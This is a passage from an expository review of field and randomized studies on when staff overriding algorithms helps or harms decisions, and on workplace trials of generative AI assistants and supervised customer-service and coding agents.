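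In July 2024 the company began explicitly counting defaults when it evaluated its officers. After that, information from outside the model improved decisions more, and personal connections harmed them less. But tiredness and complicated applications harmed them more, perhaps because officers had more to think about.

Encouragement may also help officers use their discretion better. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes a field experiment by Tian Lu in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when encouraged to evaluate AI recommendations critically instead of accepting them automatically.

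### Randomly giving lenders more discretion

Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, used random assignment to avoid the selection problem. They studied 428 suppliers that sold to businesses on credit, using a platform that scored each customer's credit risk and recommended a credit limit. The researchers gave a random half of the suppliers a slider for adjusting these scores and limits.

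The researchers could then compare all the credit each group extended, instead of adjusted limits with unadjusted ones. Suppliers chose which customers' limits to adjust, but this didn't bias the comparison because the suppliers without the slider had similar customers on average.

Suppliers with the slider ended up with customers who paid more reliably and had better credit scores. The improvement was detectable only among private firms with neither public financial statements nor social media accounts, about which the model probably had little information.

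The slider led suppliers to take on worse credit risks where they were competing for the same customers. But suppliers with the slider also gained more future orders, so they may have accepted the extra risk to win business. A study that measured only late payments would have counted these adjustments as mistakes, although they may have been profitable.

A lender that forbids overrides doesn't necessarily get rid of discretion. In *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information*, Berg, Puri and Rocholl (2013) studied loan officers who were paid more for making more loans, where lending decisions were based only on the data the officers entered. Officers re-entered applicants' data, sometimes several times, to get loans over the cut-off. Loans that took more attempts were more likely to default. The lender's records would show no overrides, even though the officers had in effect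 overruled the score.

### Overriding the order or correcting the forecast

Retail experiments suggest that the results also depend on which part of the process staff can change. George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021) discusses a field experiment by Saravanan Kesavan and Tarun Kushwaha at a car-parts retailer, where merchants could override a data-driven tool. The overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% on average. They reduced it for mature and declining products but increased it for products whose sales were still growing.

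A likely explanation is that the tool had years of sales data for a mature product but little for a newer one, and a merchant may have heard something useful about the newer product from a supplier. *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics* reports a similar pattern at a large retailer. Managers improved forecasts by selectively overriding the model when past data was scarce or conditions were uncertain, but did harm when they responded to pressure from others or to misaligned incentives.

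Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025), in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, later found the opposite average effect at a car parts chain where merchants could change the forecasts that went into an inventory algorithm. The merchants' changes increased profitability by 4.92% compared with leaving everything to the software.

Suppose a merchant learns that a garage chain will need 50 extra brake pads. If the merchant adds 50 to the forecast, the algorithm can still work out how many to stock in each shop. A merchant who overrides the final order has to do that calculation without the algorithm, and may get it wrong. This fits the laboratory finding by Balakrishnan and colleagues that people do better when they adjust an algorithm's figure than when they average it with their own.

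The two retail experiments may have differed in other ways, such as their products or the quality of the software, so they don't prove that the point of intervention caused the reversal. A retailer could test this by randomly choosing which merchants can change forecasts and which can change orders.

In forecasting, later sales can show how accurate both the tool's forecast and the merchant's would have been. That doesn't fully solve the selection problem, because better forecasts don't necessarily mean higher profits, as Kesavan and colleagues found. Running out of an expensive part may cost far more than having too many cheap ones, even if the forecasts were wrong by the same number of units.

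### When the score itself was wrong

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, let researchers see whether staff would follow mistaken advice. Workers on the county's child-welfare hotline decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 they began to see a risk score from 1 to 20, calculated by an algorithm from records such as the family's earlier contact with child services. If the algorithm predicted that a child was especially likely to be removed from home, the screen labelled the case a "mandatory" investigation, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

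The county later discovered that the algorithm had been using some incorrect data to calculate the scores, partly because database searches were mistakenly returning zeros. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared the scores workers saw with the scores they should have seen. Most of the scores workers saw were correct or close, but some were far too low or too high.

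The workers paid attention to the tool. They investigated about 45% of cases both before and after it arrived, but afterwards they chose more high-risk cases and fewer low-risk ones. They did not follow it blindly. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, compared with about 30% of the rest. They investigated 66% of all cases marked mandatory, but 57% of those the fault had wrongly marked mandatory.

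These workers treated cases with different correct scores differently even though the displayed scores were similar, so they must have been using other information. They could hear the caller's account and look up the family's records themselves, and those records were often right even when the algorithm's inputs were wrong.

The workers may not have realized that a score was mistaken. A caller might have described the same problems that the missing data would have shown, and a worker would then have been worried regardless of the score. The workers were also less successful at correcting scores that were too high, except among the highest scores.

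A "correct" score here is only what the algorithm would have calculated from the right data, so it could still be wrong about a child. Among investigated cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, social workers decided that the family needed services in more than half of the cases with an underestimated score, but in only 15% of the others. This is some separate evidence in favor of the hotline workers' choices, although social workers' decisions can also be wrong.

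Workers' ability to correct scores may depend on experience that later workers won't have. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that the staff they studied had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, a study of child-abuse hotline screening, found that less experienced workers' decisions matched the scores more closely than those of senior workers who had done the job without the tool. Early results may therefore overstate how well staff will catch errors after years of turnover.

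### The racial gap in Allegheny

Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues studied the same hotline in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022). They found that the gap between the shares of Black and white children investigated was 9% when workers made the decisions, and would have been 20% if they had followed the algorithm alone.

An article of the same name from the research group GroupLens (2022) suggests how this could happen. One worker looked at parents' criminal and medical records only for evidence of drug abuse, and said that a prison term ten years earlier "has nothing to do with what's going on today". Old convictions may raise the scores of Black families more often, so ignoring them can narrow the gap even if the worker isn't trying to.

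Rittenhouse (2026) found that introducing the algorithm reduced the county's racial disparities in both investigations and removals from home. This is compatible with the Cheng team's finding because the two studies used different baselines. Cheng's team compared workers using the tool with the tool alone, while Rittenhouse compared decisions before and after the tool arrived. If the gap were 12% with workers alone, 20% with the algorithm alone and 9% with both, Cheng's team would correctly report an improvement from 20% to 9%, and Rittenhouse would correctly report one from 12% to 9%.

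A narrower gap doesn't by itself show that workers investigated the right families. They could narrow it by missing Black children who needed help, or by investigating more white families without good reason. Rittenhouse's analysis of both kinds of error suggests that introducing the tool improved welfare for Black and white children, but it didn't test the overrides separately. Discretion can also widen a gap, as it did in Kentucky, where judges overrode lenient bail recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white defendants.

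### Advice based on a conversation

College advisers can learn things about students that never enter a database. *Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) studied the Georgia State University portion of a randomized trial at 11 institutions. There, 520 students got specially trained advisers who used algorithmic warnings about struggling students, while 517 got standard advising. After six years, the first group's graduation rate was 7% higher. Georgia State was the only institution in the trial to show significant benefits.

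The trial tested the whole programme, so it can't show how much of the benefit came from the advisers' judgement. To investigate that, the researchers used the advisers' records of more than 5,000 meetings, which listed the steps they took, such as telling a student to see an instructor or correct a class schedule.

Suppose two students have the same school grades and test scores, so an algorithm can't distinguish them. An adviser tells only one of them to see an instructor, and that student's later grades differ from the other's. The adviser may have noticed something the algorithm couldn't, such as that the student was too worried about money to concentrate. The researchers looked for links between advisers' actions and later results among students with similar data, and found them for five kinds of action. They estimate that about two in three of the advisers' actions were plausibly well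 targeted using information the algorithm didn't have.

This test can't prove the advisers' expertise, because the advice itself might have changed the student's grades even if the adviser had chosen the student at random. The advisers' written comments make expertise a more convincing explanation, since they often mention personal circumstances, career goals or money troubles. The researchers also lacked the original risk predictions, so they couldn't tell which actions departed from the algorithm's warnings. Their study therefore supports the value of human information more than the value of overrides.

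### Aversion or expertise?

Extra information alone does not make an override helpful. Hiring managers had information from interviews that the job test lacked, but the managers who most often overruled it made worse hires. Hoffman and colleagues cite research showing that interviewers are often overconfident about their ability to judge candidates. An override is more likely to help when the extra information predicts the outcome, as a garage's planned order predicts sales of brake pads, and when the person has the time and incentive to use it well.

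Override records can't establish that staff are averse to algorithms, although researchers often use the term "algorithm aversion" when staff reject good advice. The records don't show whether the same staff would have given more weight to the same advice from a person. A hiring manager who overrules a test might have overruled a colleague too. Staff may also override a score they trust. A loan officer might approve a friend's application against a model's advice while still thinking highly of the model. Hotline workers, as De-Arteaga and colleagues point out, must consider recent investigations and available resources as well as risk.

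Claims that an override reflects expertise need evidence too, because a professional's explanation can sound sensible even when the override makes the result worse. The same person may also show good judgement in some overrides and poor judgement in others. If a car-parts merchant improves orders for new products but worsens orders for old ones, the retailer could let the merchant override the tool only for new products, rather than try to change how much the merchant trusts algorithms in general.

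An employer could find out where overrides help by asking staff to record every override they want to make, then carrying out a randomly chosen half and letting the tool's recommendation stand for the rest. The cases where it stood would supply the missing third row in the example of the two shops. A retailer could do this cheaply with orders for brake pads. A child-welfare agency could not responsibly ignore half of its workers' warnings, so it would have to use weaker evidence, such as the accidental errors in Allegheny County.

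## What have randomized trials of generative AI assistants in real jobs shown?

An employer can also randomly choose who gets access to a tool, then let those people decide whether to use it. Several companies have done this with generative AI assistants, which draft text or code that a worker can change or reject. These trials use random assignment, like laboratory experiments, but people are doing their own jobs under their own managers and deadlines, so the workplace conditions that ethnographers describe can still determine whether anyone uses the tool.

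### From access to use

The effect of access is the average change among everyone given a tool, whether or not they use it. The effect of use is the change among those who use it because they were given access. Comparing users with non-users doesn't isolate the effect of use, because people who take up a new tool may already be quicker, keener or more overworked than their colleagues.

Random assignment offers a way round this. Suppose nobody can use a tool without access, 40 of every 100 people with access use it, and each of them saves five hours a week. The other 60 save nothing, so the average saving is two hours. A researcher who knows the average and the share of users can work backwards: 2 / 0.4 = 5. In general:

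effect of use = effect of access / (share using the tool with access − share using it without access)

*Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) describes a large trial of Microsoft's Copilot, which adds generative AI to Word, Outlook, Teams and other office programs. The figures here come from the team's companion paper, which covers 66 firms and 7,137 workers. Before the trial, workers spent 11.7 hours a week on email. Access to Copilot reduced this by 1.3 hours on average, and regular use reduced it by 3.6 hours. These figures imply that access raised the share of regular users by about 36 percentage points (1.3 / 3.6).

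The formula assumes that access has no effect on people it doesn't turn into regular users. That is doubtful here, because "regular" use meant using Copilot more than half the time. Someone who used it in four weeks out of ten would count as a non-user but could still have saved time. The formula attributes that saving to the regular users, so 3.6 hours is probably too high. Another version of the paper counts everyone who used the tool in the second half of the six-month trial, 80% of those with access, and estimates that they saved two hours a week.

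The definition affects how much time a buyer of licences would expect to save. A manager who bought 100 licences, saw 80 people use Copilot and multiplied 80 by 3.6 would expect to save 288 hours a week, but the effect of access implies a saving of 130 hours.

### Did the firm or the person decide?

The median worker with access used Copilot in 39% of weeks. Firms' averages ranged from 6.3% to 75%, although everyone had the same software. A worker's firm alone explained 25.6% of the variation in use, compared with 11.8% for the worker's own working habits before the trial.

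An ethnographer might reasonably see this as support for the view that workplaces determine whether people use a tool, although the researchers did not assign people to firms at random. Differences between firms therefore include the effects of everything colleagues have in common, such as their industry, their kind of work and how the firm recruited them for the trial. Past working habits, such as hours spent on email and in meetings, also reveal little about a person's curiosity, writing skill or earlier experience with chatbots. If one firm tends to hire curious people, their curiosity will count as an effect of the firm.

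The two measures also leave most of the variation unexplained, and some of it surely comes from differences between individuals. So the figures show that use of the same tool can differ greatly between workplaces, but not that the workplace matters more than the person. A firmer test would randomly assign some managers to encourage their staff to use Copilot or to set aside time for training.

The changes in how people worked support the ethnographers somewhat better. Workers with Copilot spent less time on email but replied to about as many conversations, and their time in meetings did not detectably change. The researchers suggest that people can reorganize their inboxes alone but need colleagues to agree to shorten a meeting. To test this, they compared workers who had more close colleagues with Copilot to workers who had fewer, and found no reliable difference. But even in the first group,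 an average of only 37% of close colleagues had it, so few teams could change their habits together.

The clearest time saving on documents fits this explanation less well. Regular users finished documents with several contributors about 25% sooner, perhaps because Copilot helped them keep up with their colleagues' edits.

The average effect on meeting time also hides differences between firms. Dillon and colleagues found that Copilot significantly reduced meeting time at some firms and increased it at just as many. Some workers may have used the better summaries to skip meetings, while others may have moved more of their work into meetings because the software now took the notes. Ethnographers at two different firms could therefore report opposite effects and both be accurate.

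Surveys also leave open the question of firm or person. In *From Exposure to Adoption*, Henseke (2026) analysed 2024 interviews with about 36,600 workers in 35 European countries. Of these workers, 12% used generative AI in their jobs, with national figures ranging from under 3% to about 25%. Henseke also cites surveys in which the share of American workers using it rose from 26% in late 2024 to 43% by early 2026.

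Europeans whose jobs involved many tasks suited to AI were more likely to use it. This link was stronger among people with a degree or a say in workplace decisions, but it did not vary with workplace size. Henseke takes this to suggest that individual skills and job content matter alongside company policy. Bick and colleagues, whom Henseke cites, put more weight on encouragement from employers. Neither team could assign encouragement at random, and employees keen on AI may choose employers who encourage its use.

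### Suggested replies at Alibaba

A worker could open Copilot every week and still discard every draft, so usage alone doesn't show reliance. A trial at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba measured reliance more directly by recording whether workers sent what the AI had written. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports on 5,940 customer service agents, all with less than a year in the job, who answered complaints about orders by text chat. For four weeks in early 2024, 2,895 of them, chosen at random, had an assistant that diagnosed the customer's problem and proposed a solution, which they could send with one click, edit or ignore.

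The workers used suggestions in about 22% of chats, but few were close to that average. Some 18% never used the assistant, and 6% used it in every chat. They used it less when they were handling more customers at once. Similarly, some of Zara's managers departed from their tool more often when they had more prices to set, although neither company varied the workload at random.

| Outcome | Effect of access | Effect of using suggestions in every chat instead of none |
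|---|---|---|
| Time to identify the problem | 7.9% shorter | 27.6% shorter |
| Length of the chat | 1.1% shorter | 4.1% shorter |
| Customer's rating, from 1 to 5 | 0.042 higher | 0.184 higher |
| Repeat contact about the same problem within three days | No detectable change | No detectable change |

Customers were therefore happier with the service but just as likely to come back with the same problem. Ni and colleagues point out that Alibaba's rules on what its staff could offer did not change. The assistant could help staff explain a refund decision quickly and politely, but it could not authorize a refund the rules forbade. A laboratory test of the suggestions' quality would probably have missed this limit, because it came from the company's rules rather than the tool or its users.

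### When the best workers use it least

The researchers divided the workers into fifths by their customer ratings before the trial. The bottom fifth used suggestions in 39% of chats, and access raised their ratings by 0.81 points. The top fifth used suggestions in only 18% of chats, but access lowered their ratings by 0.28 points and raised repeat contacts by 0.9 percentage points.

These results suggest that the top fifth of performers would have done better using the assistant even less than they did, though a study that measured only use might have made them look averse to algorithms. Ni and colleagues suspect that the assistant disrupted a routine that already worked. When top performers used it, they spent more time in other customers' chats and took longer to reply late in a conversation. The evidence for the extra time in other chats is fairly weak.

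Part of these estimated effects may reflect drift, because unusually high or low figures tend to move back towards the average, as at Zara. A comparison with control workers in the same fifth should remove this drift. But the ratings of bottom-fifth workers with the assistant rose from 2.18 to 2.98, and Ni and colleagues attribute almost exactly that whole gain to access, with none left to explain by an ordinary rebound. The rise in repeat contacts among top performers is less open to this doubt, because the researchers sorted people by ratings, but it is also small.

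An earlier study of customer support found a similar pattern, but without the clear losses among top performers. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 agents at a firm that introduced an AI assistant to them at different times. The introduction was not randomized, so the comparison is somewhat weaker than Alibaba's. The assistant suggested replies during conversations, and Quartz reported that agents were free to ignore them. According to Ni and colleagues' summary, agents resolved more problems per hour, less skilled and less experienced agents gained most, and customer satisfaction changed little on average. One explanation is that the assistant passed on the habits of the best agents, who had less to learn from it.

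The newest workers don't always gain the most, as Allen and Choudhury found with IT workers. Choosing the right set of instructions from a list takes some knowledge of the system, but a new customer service agent can send a prewritten reply after checking only that it makes sense.

### Developers who thought they were faster

In a 2025 trial, METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, randomly allowed or prohibited AI use for each task rather than for each developer. The trial, whose abstract appears in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, followed 16 developers through 246 tasks on established software projects that they had worked on for an average of five years.

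Developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI, with a plausible range of 2% to 39%. They had substantially overestimated how much it would speed them up. Researchers relying only on usage logs or surveys would have found willing, satisfied users and missed the slowdown.

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, describe METR's attempt to repeat the trial from August 2025 with newer tools. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones took part. With AI, tasks now took the returning developers 18% less time (plausible range 38% less to 9% more) and the new developers 4% less (15% less to 9% more).

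Becker and colleagues consider these estimates unreliable and probably too low, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join, and 30% to 50% of those who did join said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One explained, "I will feel so painful if the task is decided as AI-disallowed." METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people choosier.

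Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. With AI, five would take two hours each and the other five would still take ten, so the total would fall from 100 hours to 60. If the developer submitted only the five tasks that AI doesn't help with, the trial would show no time saved.

The time records had also become less reliable. Some developers worked on something else while an AI system completed a task, so it was unclear how many hours to count. Still, the refusals show that some developers had come to depend on AI, even though the trial could not establish how much time it saved them.

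Control groups without AI are becoming hard to find in other jobs as well. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that people in a control group may use AI without permission, and that a supplier may update the model during a trial. Most workers in the Copilot trial could use other tools such as ChatGPT. If some of the control group did, the trial measured what Copilot added to the tools people already had, which may be less than the total effect of generative AI.

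METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) compared two AI models, so that nobody had to work without AI. Participants had eight hours to make a program run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with the newer model matched the other group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours. Everyone did the same task, so participants couldn't withhold tasks that suited AI. But this made the pilot less like ordinary work than METR's earlier trials, in which developers chose tasks from their own projects.

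Surveys are easier to run than randomized trials. In one by METR (2026), respondents estimated that AI multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they knew how badly the developers in the first trial had misjudged their speed.

### Relying on an agent that does the whole task

In the customer service trials, AI made suggestions and a person decided what to do with them, but AI agents can carry out a whole task themselves. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the few randomized trials of an agent in an ordinary job. The trial ran at Alibaba in August 2024, so it tested a much earlier system than those now available. Of 647 customer service workers, 302 were randomly assigned to supervise an agent that held entire conversations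 about standard problems. They handled all their other chats themselves.

Here, the supervisor relies on the agent by letting its work go through without checking it or stepping in. This differs somewhat from reliance in a judge-advisor experiment, because the supervisor has no first estimate to move towards the agent's advice and may make no decision about a chat at all.

Being too busy to pay attention has opposite effects on people's reliance on assistants and agents. A radiologist with no time to look at a tool's marks ends up ignoring the tool, while a supervisor with no time to look at an agent's conversations ends up relying on it completely. A heavy workload could therefore lead people in the same office to neglect an assistant and rely too much on an agent.

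At Alibaba, workers and monitoring software both checked the AI agent's chats. The software handed a chat to a worker when the problem was beyond the agent or the customer seemed frustrated, and workers could also take over sooner. The table shows what happened in the 11,069 chats that the agent began, compared with similar chats that control workers handled alone.

| How the chat went | Share of chats | Customer's rating | Repeat contacts within a week |
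|---|---|---|---|
| Software handed it over because the problem was beyond the agent | 44.1% | No detectable change | No detectable change |
| Software handed it over because of the customer's mood | 8.6% | 0.93 lower | 6 percentage points higher |
| Worker took over first | 12.3% | 0.52 lower | 3.2 points lower (weak evidence) |
| Agent finished alone | 35.0% | 0.86 lower | No detectable change |

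The alarm software started more than half of the handovers, so the workers were relying on it as well as on the agent. The agent finished 35% of the conversations alone, but like an agreement rate, this figure doesn't show whether a worker read and approved a conversation or never looked at it.

Wang and colleagues conclude that workers should step in early, before a customer gets angry. That is plausible, but the trial did not randomize when workers stepped in. The researchers matched chats by customer, worker and type of problem, but could not account for whether the customer would have become angry with a human too, so some of the chats that went badly might have gone badly anyway. Workers also chose which chats to take over, and may have picked those they could still save.

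The overall effects of access are more reliable because access was randomly assigned. Among chats suitable for the agent, access shortened the average chat by 16.8% and lowered ratings by 0.41 points. In the workers' other chats, which the agent did not handle, ratings rose by 0.09 points. Workers switched away from these chats less often, apparently because the agent had taken over some of their load. Pay may also have contributed, since workers earned a bonus for quality on the chats they handled themselves, while pay for the agent's chats seems to have depended only on their number.

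Because access also improved how well people did the rest of their job, dividing the effect of access by the share of chats the agent handled would give a misleading estimate of the effect of use. This calculation is valid only if access changes nothing where people don't use the tool.

Agents can also shift work from one person to another. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used records from 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Developers became more productive with agents, but colleagues took longer to review the code, left more comments and sent a larger share back for changes. Output therefore rose less than developers' productivity did. This is weaker evidence than a randomized trial because the firms chose when to adopt. Still, it suggests that a developer can rely heavily on an agent while a reviewer does the checking.

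Checking an agent's work requires enough knowledge to recognize a mistake. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) describes 20 professionals who took a data-science hiring test with an agent while thinking aloud. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were also more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts finished less, but they more often broke the work into parts and examined what the agent produced. If an employer counted only completed tasks, the experts might appear to use the agent badly.

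Longer trials of agents have begun. In *Creating AI Coworkers* (2026), a registered trial due to run until July 2027, employees of a large consulting firm can build and train their own agents. A year is long enough to see whether people check an agent less as they get used to it, which a test lasting a few hours can't show.
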